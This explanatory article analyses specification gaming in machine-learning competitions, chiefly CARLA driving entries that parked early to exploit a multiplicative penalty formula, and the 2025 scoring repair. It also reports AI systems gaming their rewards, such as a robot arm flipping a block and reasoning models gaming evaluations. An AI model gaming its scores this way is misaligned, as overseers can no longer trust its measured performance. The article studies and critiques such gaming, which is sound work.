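# What safety-oriented machine-learning competitions reveal about specification gaming

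## What counts as gaming a competition

In the 2024 CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge, a public contest for software that drives a simulated car, two of the leading teams programmed their cars to stop permanently after about two kilometres, although the routes were several times that long. They scored higher this way because, for each further kilometre, the penalties for collisions and traffic offences would have outweighed the credit for distance.

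Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated rule while failing the purpose behind it. CARLA's organisers wanted cars that reach their destination safely. Other contests have asked for software that keeps a power grid running, image classifiers that withstand adversarial inputs (inputs an attacker has altered to cause a mistake), and detectors of harmful content or of backdoors (hidden behaviours someone has planted in a model). In several of these contests, high-scoring entries earned points in ways the organisers did not want. These cases also matter for alignment evaluations, which test whether an AI system pursues the goals and respects the limits its developers intend, because those evaluations turn behaviour into a score too.

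### How a competition works

CARLA is an open driving simulator with a standing leaderboard, which the challenge reuses. In CARLA's task, an entry must drive predefined routes through city streets, motorways and countryside, in sun, rain, fog and darkness, while coping with merging traffic, pedestrians and emergency vehicles. The simulator supplies these situations, whereas many other contests use a dataset, such as a collection of labelled images or messages.

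The scoring rule is the formula or procedure that turns an entry's behaviour into its rank. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the version in force in 2024, defines the driving score for each route as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The average score over all routes, which can be at most 100, determines an entry's rank.

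The evaluator is the software that runs an entry and computes its score. CARLA's evaluator sends the entry sensor readings, logs each infraction, and ends a route early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. The goal therefore exists in three versions: the organisers' aim, the formula on the web page, and the code. An entry can exploit a gap between the aim and the formula, or between the formula and the code.

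Teams see their standing on a public leaderboard, and CARLA currently allows each of them 20 submissions a month. The final ranking depends on a hidden test set, meaning cases that competitors never see. The 2024 competition had 90 public training routes in one simulated town, 20 public validation routes in another, and secret test routes in a third, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024). Keeping the test routes secret stops teams from memorising them but doesn't hide the scoring formula.

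*CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) names a champion, a runner-up and an innovation award winner. The champion scored 6.9 out of 100. When every entry is that far from solving the task, a trick worth two or three points can determine the ranking.

### The definition and its history

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early description of the problem, which it called reward hacking. The paper mainly considered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Sometimes the designer's objective has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". In the paper's example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes.

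A group at DeepMind popularized the term specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their cases, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward formula, so a competition's specification includes its simulator and dataset.

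*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the idea by defining a proxy reward as unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Over all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, a proxy that ranks behaviours differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a target. So for practically any imperfect score, some behaviour exists that games it, though a competitor may not find it.

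The most recent definition is also the easiest to apply. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation function. In a competition, the organisers take the place of the developers or users. The paper reports such behaviour in every language model tested.

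### Goodhart's law

The usual explanation for all this is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own 1975 remark was narrower and concerned statistical regularities that break down once a government leans on them for control. For competitions it helps to write the law as an equation,

M = G + ξ,

where M is an entry's score, G is how well it serves the organiser's aim, and ξ is the gap between the two. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that whoever selects for high M selects for high G and also for high ξ. No inexact measure escapes this. Plain luck is enough to produce it. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, the technical report on the entry that won CARLA's camera-and-sensor track, list three submissions of the same model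 with scores of 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3, a mean of 5.87. The ranking recorded 6.87.

How much harm the gap does depends on how it relates to the goal. Suppose that G and ξ follow normal distributions across entries, with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that entries scoring above a high threshold m have an expected true quality of about

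m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the factor is 0.8, so the winner is somewhat worse than its score suggests, but choosing high scorers still means choosing good entries. In this case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, the correlation between score and quality approaches zero among the top entries, but expected quality keeps rising. Their proof assumes that the goal varies more than the gap does. If the gap instead varies more and tends to grow as the goal falls (a = 1, b = 4, c = −1.5), the factor is −0.25, and a better score means a worse entry. They also construct a "strong" case, in which the gap takes extreme values fairly often and expected quality falls to its minimum as the score rises.

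The stopping cars resemble the negative case, since they gained points by giving up distance, and not by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant put situations in which other people respond to the measure in a separate category, adversarial Goodhart. Their example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. An organiser who offers a prize for a high score is in the same position as the official who offered the bounty.

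Goodhart's law is too broad to determine which cases count as gaming. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats ordinary overfitting as an instance of it, but overfitting is a separate problem from gaming and needs a different remedy.

### Gaming, rule-breaking, overfitting and fair optimisation

Fair optimisation raises the score by doing the job better. For example, Renz and colleagues had their model predict a path in space as well as a series of timed positions. The rate of collisions with static objects fell from 0.68 to zero, and the driving score rose from 3.21 to 4.49. The same team also stopped its car early, so the categories apply to parts of an entry rather than to teams.

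An entry overfits to the test when it does better on the test cases than on new cases of the same kind. A team that tries twenty settings on the leaderboard and keeps the best will usually overfit a little without meaning to.

Whether an entry breaks the rules depends on what the organisers wrote down. CARLA bans teams whose entries use the simulator's internal data on where everything is. It also forbids attacks on the leaderboard's infrastructure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a similar distinction for learning agents between reward gaming, which exploits a flaw in the reward function, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward.

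Gaming stays within the written rules and works on any test case, old or new, because it exploits the scoring rule or how the organisers built the test. CARLA's organisers gave awards to both stopping teams.

| | Within the written rules? | New cases of the same kind, same formula | Another reasonable measure of the same aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair optimisation | Yes | Gain remains | Gain remains |
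| Specification gaming | Yes | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Overfitting to the test | Yes | Gain disappears | Gain may remain on the old cases |
| Rule-breaking | No | Depends on the offence | Depends on the offence |

Gaming is hard to distinguish from fair optimisation. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block and AlphaGo's Move 37 on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions. Move 37 was a surprising play that helped the program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They concede that they have no objective way to tell gaming from fair optimisation, but two working tests can separate them in most cases.

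One criterion is the rule-change test, under which a behaviour counts as gaming if the organiser would change the rule after seeing it. CARLA's organisers wrote that early stopping went "against the spirit of the leaderboard", and their *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, which took effect in March 2025, contains a new penalty formula. The test is imperfect because organisers also change rules for other reasons, such as cost, and may leave a known flaw alone so that old and new scores stay comparable.

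The other test, the second-measure test, is whether the gain would vanish under another reasonable measure of the same aim. When Zimmerlin and colleagues rescored their own car with a formula based on infractions per kilometre, stopping early no longer improved the score. Leike, Martic and colleagues had already used two measures in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). They built small test worlds, each with a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that tracks what the designers want. Contest organisers rarely write down such a performance function in advance, so a critic who is free to choose the second measure can make any gain disappear. The second measure therefore has to serve an aim that the organisers had stated or plainly took for granted.

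Three invented cases show where the tests strain.

A driving contest might score collisions and distance but not time, and an entry might win it by driving everywhere at 10 km/h. If the contest is about driving on public roads, both tests point to gaming, because the organisers would add a speed requirement (CARLA already penalises cars that lag behind nearby traffic) and a measure that included travel time would erase the gain. If the contest is for delivery carts in hospital corridors, the same slow driving might be exactly right, so whether it counts as gaming depends on what the contest is for.

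A contest for detecting threatening messages might take its threats from one website and its harmless messages from another, where a moderator corrects the punctuation. An entry that only checks for a final full stop would classify nearly every message correctly. It would do as well on new messages from the same two sites, so it has not overfitted to the test cases, but it would fail on messages from a third site. The organisers would rebuild the dataset and keep the scoring formula, but the dataset is also part of the specification. The entry is therefore gaming the contest, whether or not the team knew that its model relied on punctuation.

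The last example is a contest for spotting pedestrians in photographs. The winner averages the output of forty neural networks and finds slightly more pedestrians than anyone else, but is far too slow to run in a car. The tests give conflicting results here, because the organisers might well add a time limit next year, yet the gain holds up on every other measure of accuracy. If the organisers asked only for accuracy, this is fair optimisation of an incomplete aim, but the case for calling it gaming is much stronger if they asked for something a car could use.

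In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) draw the boundary elsewhere. They studied nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and separated creative work from mechanical work such as brute-force tuning. They call the extra mechanical work that competition induces "performance manipulation". Organisers may prefer ideas to tuning, but tuning that improves predictions on new data passes the second-measure test and is not gaming by the definition used here.

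### Who found the exploit

In the Lego case a learning algorithm found the loophole, which surprised its designers, whereas in the CARLA case people found it. They studied the formula, estimated the best stopping distance, and wrote a few lines of code that tracked the distance travelled and halted the car without any input from the neural networks that drove it.

A human-designed exploit is good evidence that a scoring rule had a flaw and that capable people with something to win will use it, but it is no evidence that a trained system would have found the flaw by itself. A learned exploit does show that a trained system can find it, at least with the training method and environment in question. Some cases fall in between, as when a team trains a policy directly on the contest's score, sees it score well by doing something odd, and submits it anyway. A description of such a case should say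 both that the algorithm found the exploit and that the team chose to submit it.

### Grades of evidence

Claims that a competition was gamed rest on four kinds of evidence.

An organiser's statement is the best source on the contest's purpose. CARLA's notice about early stopping makes clear that the organisers disliked the practice, but it does not include the names or number of teams that used it.

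A competitor's own report is the best source on how an entry gamed the competition and whether the team intended it. Renz and colleagues say explicitly that they stopped their car to suit the scoring formula, and they give the official score for each stopping distance they tried. People seldom invent such admissions, but teams choose whether to write a report and what to include in it.

In later re-testing by others, someone outside the team runs the entry, or a copy of it, under changed conditions, such as new cases, another formula or a stronger attack. This measures the size of the gain and guards against a team's misreading of its own work, but it doesn't show what the team intended. The rescoring by Zimmerlin and colleagues was a proper comparison, but it counts as a competitor's report because they rescored their own entry.

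Scores alone are the weakest evidence of gaming. Zimmerlin and colleagues noticed that none of the good submissions to the 2024 leaderboard completed more than about 18 percent of the distance, and concluded that all of them stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". They may be right, but bad driving can also lower completion, because the evaluator cuts a route short when a car gets lost or stuck. In their own trials on the public routes, UniAD, an older driving model with no stopping rule, completed 1.42 percent.

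The published cases show that gaming happens and how it works, but they cannot show how common it is, because nobody has counted the entries that someone examined for gaming and found clean. The cases are also a selective sample. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of surprising behaviour by learning systems, 16 of which had never appeared in print, and notes that researchers seldom document such episodes formally and mostly pass them on as anecdotes. The list that Krakovna and colleagues keep, which had about 60 examples in 2020, grew out of earlier lists and voluntary contributions. Published accounts of competitions are probably even more selective, because winners write reports more often than losers do and an organiser has little reason to publicise a flaw before fixing it.

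## Scores that reward stopping early: the CARLA driving leaderboard

### Long routes and multiplied penalties

Slow driving was the problem on CARLA's leaderboard before early stopping was. The first version opened in 2020 with routes of one to two kilometres and no penalty for low speed. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the team that won in 2024, reports that most models drove very slowly, which made it much easier to react to other road users. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adds that pedestrians became irrelevant at those speeds and that cars could ignore stop signs completely.

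By 2023 the best score had risen from under 10 to nearly 80, and the organisers brought in version 2.0, which penalises cars that lag behind traffic. *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (Zimmerlin, 2024), a master's thesis by a member of the runner-up team, describes how much harder the task became. Entries now face speed limits of up to 120 km/h and 38 kinds of scenario, such as passing a construction site in the oncoming lane or braking for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car. The secret test routes average 10.295 km, and the public routes have around 100 scenarios each. TransFuser, one of the leading models on the old leaderboard, scored 66.32 on that version and 0.58 on the new one without retraining.

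Version 2.0 multiplies a route's score by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for a collision with a pedestrian, 0.6 for one with another vehicle and 0.65 for one with a static object. It is 0.7 for running a red light, failing to yield to an emergency vehicle or letting a scenario time out, and 0.8 for running a stop sign. These factors compound quickly over 100 scenarios. Zimmerlin gives the example of a car that hits another vehicle in a fifth of the 93 scenarios on a validation route and makes no other mistake. With about 19 collisions, it would score 100 × 0.6^19, or about 0.006, even if it finished the route.

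A car that stood still, by contrast, lost credit only for the distance it had not driven, since the evaluator deducts nothing when it ends a route after 180 seconds of inaction. The new minimum-speed penalty did not affect stationary cars either, because CARLA applied it each time a car completed a quarter of the route. A car that stops after 2 km of a 10 km route never reaches the first check.

### When stopping pays

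Zimmerlin and colleagues worked out the best place to stop. Suppose that a route is L kilometres long, that the car completes a fraction x of it, and that infractions come at a steady rate, so that each kilometre multiplies the score by the same factor I. The expected score is then roughly

S(x) = 100 · x · I^(Lx).

The x in the middle is the credit for distance, and I^(Lx) is the accumulated penalty. To find the maximum, set the derivative to zero:

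100 · I^(Lx) · (1 + Lx · ln I) = 0, which gives x = −1 / (L · ln I).

Since I is less than 1, its logarithm is negative and x is positive. The best stopping distance in kilometres is −1 / ln I, which doesn't depend on the length of the route. A car that stops there always has a penalty factor of 1/e, or about 0.37.

If the formula gives an x above 1, the car should drive to the end. This happens when I is greater than e^(−1/L), which is 0.907 for the test routes. For a car whose only fault is hitting other vehicles, that threshold is about two collisions per route. Because the penalties multiply, longer routes increase the incentive to stop. On a route of 1.5 km, typical of the first leaderboard, the threshold is 0.51, so stopping early would have raised the score only for a car that lost about half its score every kilometre.

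Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 for their car from runs on the public validation routes. This gives x = 0.115, or 1.18 km. The expected score for stopping there is 4.2, compared with 0.017 for driving the whole route.

The steady rate is a simplification, as Zimmerlin acknowledges, because infractions come in whole numbers and hazards are not evenly spread. Putting the average number of infractions into the exponent is also a simplification. For example, a car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre and does nothing else wrong has I = 0.43, since 0.6^1.65 = 0.43. If those collisions happen at random, some runs have few of them and keep most of their score, so the average penalty factor after d kilometres is e^(−0.4 × 1.65 × d), which is higher than 0.43^d. On this calculation the car should still stop early, after 1.5 km, with an expected score of 5.4.

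### What the two teams did

Zimmerlin's team did use 1.5 km, but for a different reason. Its early submissions suggested that the secret routes had fewer scenarios per kilometre than the public ones, so it moved the stopping point from 1.18 km to 1.5 km. The car measured its distance by adding up readings from its speed sensor, because the simulated GPS was too noisy. At 1.5 km the software set the target speed to zero, and the car stood still until the evaluator's 180 seconds ran out. The entry came second on the sensor track with a score of 5.18, and first on the map track, where entries also receive a detailed road map, with 5.56. Zimmerlin reports a field of 40 teams and 280 submissions. Technical faults kept the entry from running on some of the routes, so its official scores are somewhat less reliable than they appear.

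Zimmerlin and colleagues measured the effect of stopping by running their model, TransFuser++, on the 20 validation routes with and without the rule. They trained one version on all the public towns and another on all but the town that contains the validation routes. Each row is an average of three evaluations.

| Training data | Stops early? | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
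| All public towns | No | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All public towns | Yes | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Validation town withheld | No | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Validation town withheld | Yes | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

The car scored less than a fifth as much when it covered two thirds of its routes as when it parked near the start. In a separate comparison in Zimmerlin's thesis, on the same routes, stopping raised the score from 0.70 to 4.81.

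The paper reports a stopping distance of 1 km for these runs, but the validation routes average 12.39 km, so a completion of 11.47 percent suggests a distance nearer 1.4 km. (In the thesis, stopping at 1 km gave 8.0 percent.) The formula also underestimates how well a car does by driving on. For a car with I = 0.43 that covers 68.5 percent of a 12.39 km route, it predicts about 0.05, but the measured value was 0.96, probably because a few lucky or easy routes pull up the average. The incentive to stop early was therefore real but smaller than the formula implies.

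The winning team also stopped its car on purpose. Renz and colleagues had their software track the distance and, once past the limit, wait until the steering angle was close to zero, so that the car wouldn't come to rest in the middle of an intersection where others might hit it. They couldn't calculate the best distance exactly because the routes were secret. A rough estimate gave them a range, and they used official submissions to choose within it:

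| Stopping distance | Official driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

Scores at the best and worst distance limits differ by 2.94 points, while the winner finished only 1.69 points ahead of Zimmerlin's team on the sensor track. Some of that 2.94-point difference is luck. The repeated submissions described earlier used the 2,100 m limit and averaged 5.87, and three more at 2,400 m averaged 5.8, so the apparent advantage of 2,100 m is noise. The drop at 1,300 m is larger, but it comes from one submission.

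Keeping the test routes secret did little to prevent this. A team needs only a rough infraction rate to know that its car should stop early, and it can use feedback from the leaderboard to work out where.

Early stopping also makes the progress reported in 2024 hard to interpret. The best earlier score was 1.23, by an entry called LRM, and the two teams reported improvements of 458 and 355 percent. Those gains are about as large as the effect of early stopping on the validation routes, but they aren't all an artefact. TransFuser++ drove further and more cleanly than LRM, covering 11.8 percent of its routes with a penalty factor of 0.47, compared with 9.6 percent and 0.32. The scores don't show how much better TransFuser++ was over ten kilometres.

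### Did every good entry stop early?

Two of the good submissions certainly stopped early. Zimmerlin and colleagues claim that the rest did too, "explicitly or implicitly", but this is an inference. An earlier winner shows how a car can benefit from stopping even if nobody planned it.

Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture*, describe Kyber-E2E, Huawei's entry, which won the map track in 2023 after completing 5.3 percent of the distance. To see which parts of the system mattered, they tested versions of it on the validation routes, giving individual parts either sensor data or perfect information from the simulator. They also removed the part that used the road map to correct errors in detecting objects. Without it, the car often got stuck behind things that weren't there, and its route completion fell from 39.0 to 8.6 percent, but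 its driving score rose from 1.99 to 2.45.

Zhang and colleagues correctly blamed the metric. In their example, a car that drives 10 percent of a route and has one infraction with a factor of 0.5 scores 5, while a car that drives 40 percent and has four such infractions scores 40 × 0.5^4, or 2.5. Both cars have the same number of infractions per kilometre. They describe no stopping rule in the entry, so the early stopping looks like an accident that the scoring formula rewarded.

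The official infraction statistics, which Zimmerlin reproduces, allow a rough check on the wider claim. A car that always parks after d kilometres should record about 1/d "blocked" events per kilometre. For Zimmerlin's two entries, which parked at 1.5 km, the expected rate is 0.67, and the leaderboard recorded 0.69 and 0.73. For the winner, at 2.1 km, the expected rate is 0.48, and the leaderboard recorded 0.45. Kyber-E2E, which by then had a score of 3.5 and a completion of 8.5 percent, has a rate of zero, so something other than standing still for three minutes ended its routes. It may have strayed off the route or run into a software error. A team could also end a route by making its software fail on purpose, but there is no evidence that anyone did so.

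"Implicitly" therefore has to cover cars that merely broke down early. Early termination here means a deliberate choice, which the public record establishes for two teams. More teams probably did it, since CARLA says that participants in general "figured out over time" that finishing the route was not the best strategy.

### The repair of March 2025

The organisers' account of the flaw agrees with the teams'. CARLA blames "the exponential nature of the infraction score", which meant that "continuing to move risks higher penalties than staying still". As a result, participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving software. Version 2.1 kept the routes and the scenarios but replaced the product of factors with

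P = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j · n_j),

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is a coefficient for their severity.

For a single infraction the new rule is almost the same as the old one. The difference comes with repetition:

| Infraction | Old factor | New coefficient | New factor, one infraction | Old and new factors, ten infractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.001 and 0.09 |
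| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.006 and 0.13 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.013 and 0.14 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.028 and 0.20 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.107 and 0.29 |

With a constant infraction rate, driving further now always raises the score. Let C be the sum of the coefficients times the number of infractions per kilometre. After d kilometres the score is

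S(d) = 100 · (d / L) / (1 + C·d),

and its derivative is 100 / (L · (1 + C·d)²), which is positive for every d. The result also holds if infractions arrive at random with a constant average rate, because none of CARLA's coefficients is greater than 1. If a car's only fault is hitting pedestrians, at an average of r per kilometre, its expected score is 100 · (1 − e^(−r·d)) / (r·L), which rises with d too.

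It rises more and more slowly, though. The table shows what the two formulas give for the same car, which hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre on a 10.295 km route, when its average number of collisions is inserted directly into each formula.

| Distance driven | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 1.18 km | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 km | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 3 km | 2.3 | 6.5 |
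| 5 km | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| 10.295 km | 0.02 | 7.8 |

Under the new rule, stopping halfway no longer improves this car's score, but finishing the route adds only about half a point.

### What the repair leaves open

The proof assumes that the danger ahead is the same everywhere and that the car's software doesn't know when it is coming. Suppose instead that a car has driven 90 percent of a route without an infraction and that its software can estimate the danger on the last stretch. If it stops for good, it scores 90. If it continues, it finishes with a score of 100, or with 50 if it hits a pedestrian on the way. With a collision probability of q, the expected score for continuing is

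100 · (1 − q) + 50 · q = 100 − 50q,

which is less than 90 whenever q is above 0.2. The old rule gives exactly the same answer, because both versions halve the score for a first pedestrian collision.

Version 2.1 changed which cars gain by stopping early. Under version 2.0, a car at this point on the route gained by stopping if q was above 0.2, no matter how many infractions it already had. Under version 2.1, a car that has already hit two pedestrians gains only if q is above 0.4, and one that has hit eight never gains, because each further collision takes away a smaller share of the remaining score. The old rule rewarded bad drivers for stopping near the start, while the incentive that remains is smaller and applies mostly to good drivers near the end.

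A safe driver should stop before a likely collision, wait for the pedestrian to cross, and then drive on. The car in this example gets its 90 points by never moving again, and version 2.1 still ends a blocked route after 180 seconds with no separate penalty.

The gap matters little for now. Today's models rarely get through 90 percent of a long route, let alone cleanly, and to exploit the gap they would also need to forecast their own collisions well. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, built a similar forecaster, a module that takes the last few seconds of video and outputs a collision risk between 0 and 1. They use it to improve driving, not to decide when to stop. On simulated clips it reached an AUC of 0.672. (AUC is the chance that the module gives a random collision clip a higher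 risk than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing.) That is too weak for a stopping rule that would raise scores, but a better version would help both with driving and with deciding when to stop.

### Two other repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed the normalised driving score, which keeps the multiplied factors but uses the number of infractions per kilometre in the exponents instead of the total number. The penalty then equals the per-kilometre factor I however far the car drives, so the expected score is 100 · x · I, which rises linearly with x. In their test on the validation routes, the car that kept driving scored 5.02 under this rule and the car that stopped after 1 km scored 0.98, reversing the original ranking.

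Under this rule, whether the car at 90 percent gains by stopping depends on how severe the penalties are. With the original factor of 0.5, one pedestrian collision on a 10.295 km route multiplies the score by 0.5^(1/10.295), or 0.935. Continuing then yields at least 93.5 points, so the car scores higher by going on even if the collision is certain. But hitting a pedestrian now lowers the score on a full route by only 6.5 points. Zimmerlin's team reduced all the factors to a fifth of their original values to bring the scores back into a familiar range, which turns 0.5 into 0.1. The collision then lowers the score by 20 points, and stopping again gives the higher expected score if the probability of a collision is above one half.

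Any repair that only reshapes the penalty has this problem. As long as stopping carries no penalty, a car near the end of a route benefits from stopping whenever it expects to lose more points to an accident than it would earn by covering the remaining distance. Heavy accident penalties make that expected loss large. Penalizing cars that end a route by standing still would reduce the incentive directly, but it would also penalize cars boxed in by traffic.

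Bench2Drive, a set of test routes that another group published in 2024, uses only short routes. It has 220 of them, five for each of 44 scenarios, and each is about 150 metres long and contains a single dangerous situation. Like the leaderboard, it is a closed-loop test, meaning that the car's own actions determine what it meets next, which is not fully possible in tests on recorded traffic. Its driving score multiplies the same factors as version 2.0, except for the minimum-speed penalty, and a separate efficiency measure compares the car's speed with that of the traffic around it. Its success rate is the share of routes that a car completes without any infraction, so a parked car scores zero on it.

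Renz and colleagues write that the trade-off behind early stopping doesn't occur on such short routes. That is right for stopping at a fixed distance, which would raise the driving score only if the car had about two vehicle collisions every 150 metres. But a car that has completed more than half of the route could score slightly higher by stopping if it can predict a pedestrian collision with near certainty. Stopping early doesn't raise the success rate, so this case isn't a problem if people look at both numbers.

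Short routes have their own drawback because they don't let errors accumulate. The base model of Renz and colleagues, which scored 6.87 in the official challenge, has a driving score of 85.94 and a success rate of 66.82 percent on Bench2Drive. If a car solves two out of three scenarios and the outcomes are independent, it has almost no chance of getting through 100 in a row. Koran and colleagues object that such brief scenarios don't reflect the planning a long route requires. They also point out that models have usually seen the test towns during training, so Bench2Drive is a weak test of driving in an unfamiliar place.

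It does allow a comparison of the two leading teams that stopping early doesn't affect. TransFuser++ has a driving score of 84.21 and a success rate of 67.27 percent on this test, so the two models perform almost equally well. The winner's lead of a third in the official challenge may be due more to the choice of stopping distance and to luck than to better driving, although a test of isolated scenarios could miss a real difference over longer distances.

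### Scores since the repair

There is little official evidence of how competitors have responded to version 2.1. The leaderboard closed temporarily in June 2024, before the winning team could submit its final model. CARLA announced the new version for March 2025, but Koran and colleagues describe the official test server as inactive in 2026. Researchers have therefore been testing on the public validation routes, and they don't all use the same scoring rule. *PlanT 2.0* reports normalised driving scores, while *Self-driving cars* (2025), a comparison of motion planners, still used version 2.0 as its common platform.

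The results under the normalised score are these:

| Model | Validation town in training data? | Normalised driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Yes | 4.94 | 68.5% |
| TransFuser++ | No | 2.12 | 50.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Yes | 28.6 | 90.6% |
| PlanT 2.0 | No | 13.4 | 83.4% |
| PDM-Lite | Rule-based | 61.55 | 92.4% |

The simulator gives PlanT 2.0 and PDM-Lite the exact positions of other road users, which CARLA forbids in its competition, so only TransFuser++ is comparable with a normal entry. None of these cars used a stopping rule. PDM-Lite scored 40.20 under the original formula while driving nearly the full distance. That formula rewarded finishing the route, but only for a driver far better than any entrant.

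Under the version 2.1 formula, Koran and colleagues measured a driving score of 4.44 for TransFuser++, with 39.3 percent of the distance completed and no early stopping. Adding their collision-risk module and retraining briefly raised the score to 5.07, a statistically significant difference across the 20 routes (p = 0.016). A version trained from scratch with the module drove further, completing 46.4 percent, but had more infractions of other kinds and scored 4.88. Driving further still doesn't guarantee a higher score under the new formula if it brings enough extra infractions.

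Nobody has published a comparison of the same car with and without a stopping rule under version 2.1, but an estimate suggests the scores would be close. Koran and colleagues recorded 1.647 collisions per kilometre for TransFuser++. If it had parked after 1.5 km of a 12.39 km route, and every collision had been with a vehicle, its score would have been 12.1 / (1 + 0.7 × 1.647 × 1.5), or 4.4. That is about what the car scored by driving more than three times as far. The estimate leaves out other infractions, which would lower it, and random variation between runs, which would raise it. The proof that driving farther always raises the score assumes a constant infraction rate. In practice, cars get stuck after a crash and collect further penalties, so stopping early might still not lower a weak model's score.

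## Driving planners built around the metric

The teams that parked their cars on CARLA's long routes used the scoring formula once, to choose a stopping distance. Some driving software instead applies a formula close to the official one at every planning step. It simulates several ways of driving the next few seconds, scores each one, and follows the best. This can be gaming or ordinary good engineering, and the winning entry of a 2023 contest contains an example of each.

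### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and log replay

The contest used nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,282 hours of recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark, which tests the planner, the part of driving software that decides where the car goes next. The planner receives a detailed map and the exact positions of everything around the car, so nuPlan does not test whether the software can detect objects.

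An open-loop test compares the planned path with the path the human driver took, then moves the car along the human's path whatever the plan was, so the planner's mistakes don't affect where the car goes. In a closed-loop test, such as CARLA's, the car goes where the planner sends it, so the test needs a way to move the other road users. One way is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does.

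Suppose the human driver in the recording passed a pedestrian at the kerb at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), with another car 15 metres behind. A cautious planner brakes at 4 m/s² in case the pedestrian steps out. A real driver behind it would slow down, but the following car is replayed from the recording, so it keeps its speed, closes the gap in 2.7 seconds and hits the braking car. A planner that ignores the pedestrian has no collision. nuPlan counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault, which can remove the undeserved penalty, but the rest of the simulated scene could not happen on a real road.

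nuPlan also offers reactive traffic, in which other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that accelerates towards a target speed and slows down to keep a gap. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, find replayed traffic too aggressive, because it ignores the tested car, and IDM traffic too passive. The human driver's own recorded path gets a closed-loop score of 94 out of 100 in replayed traffic and only 80 in reactive traffic, since a recording can't respond to cars that no longer do what they did on the day. A planner that scores 92 in reactive traffic has therefore not outdriven a person.

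### The 2023 nuPlan challenge

The challenge ranked entries by the mean of three scores: open-loop, closed-loop with log replay, and closed-loop with reactive traffic. The open-loop score depends on errors in position and heading up to eight seconds ahead, and drops to zero for a scenario if the errors are too large. The closed-loop scores take a weighted average of time to collision (5), progress (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2), then multiply it by factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the road and driving on the wrong side. Another factor reduces the score to zero if the car makes too little progress. This factor is a guard test, an extra pass-or-fail check that blocks a known unwanted solution. CARLA had no similar check for parked cars.

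Dauner and colleagues won against 24 other teams. The core of their entry, PDM-Closed (Predictive Driver Model), has no learned parts. It finds the centre line of the route and forecasts other road users by assuming they keep their current velocity. It then generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane. It simulates four seconds of each path with a copy of nuPlan's own vehicle model and scores the results with a function that closely resembles the official closed-loop score. The car follows the best candidate, or brakes hard if even that one would collide within two seconds.

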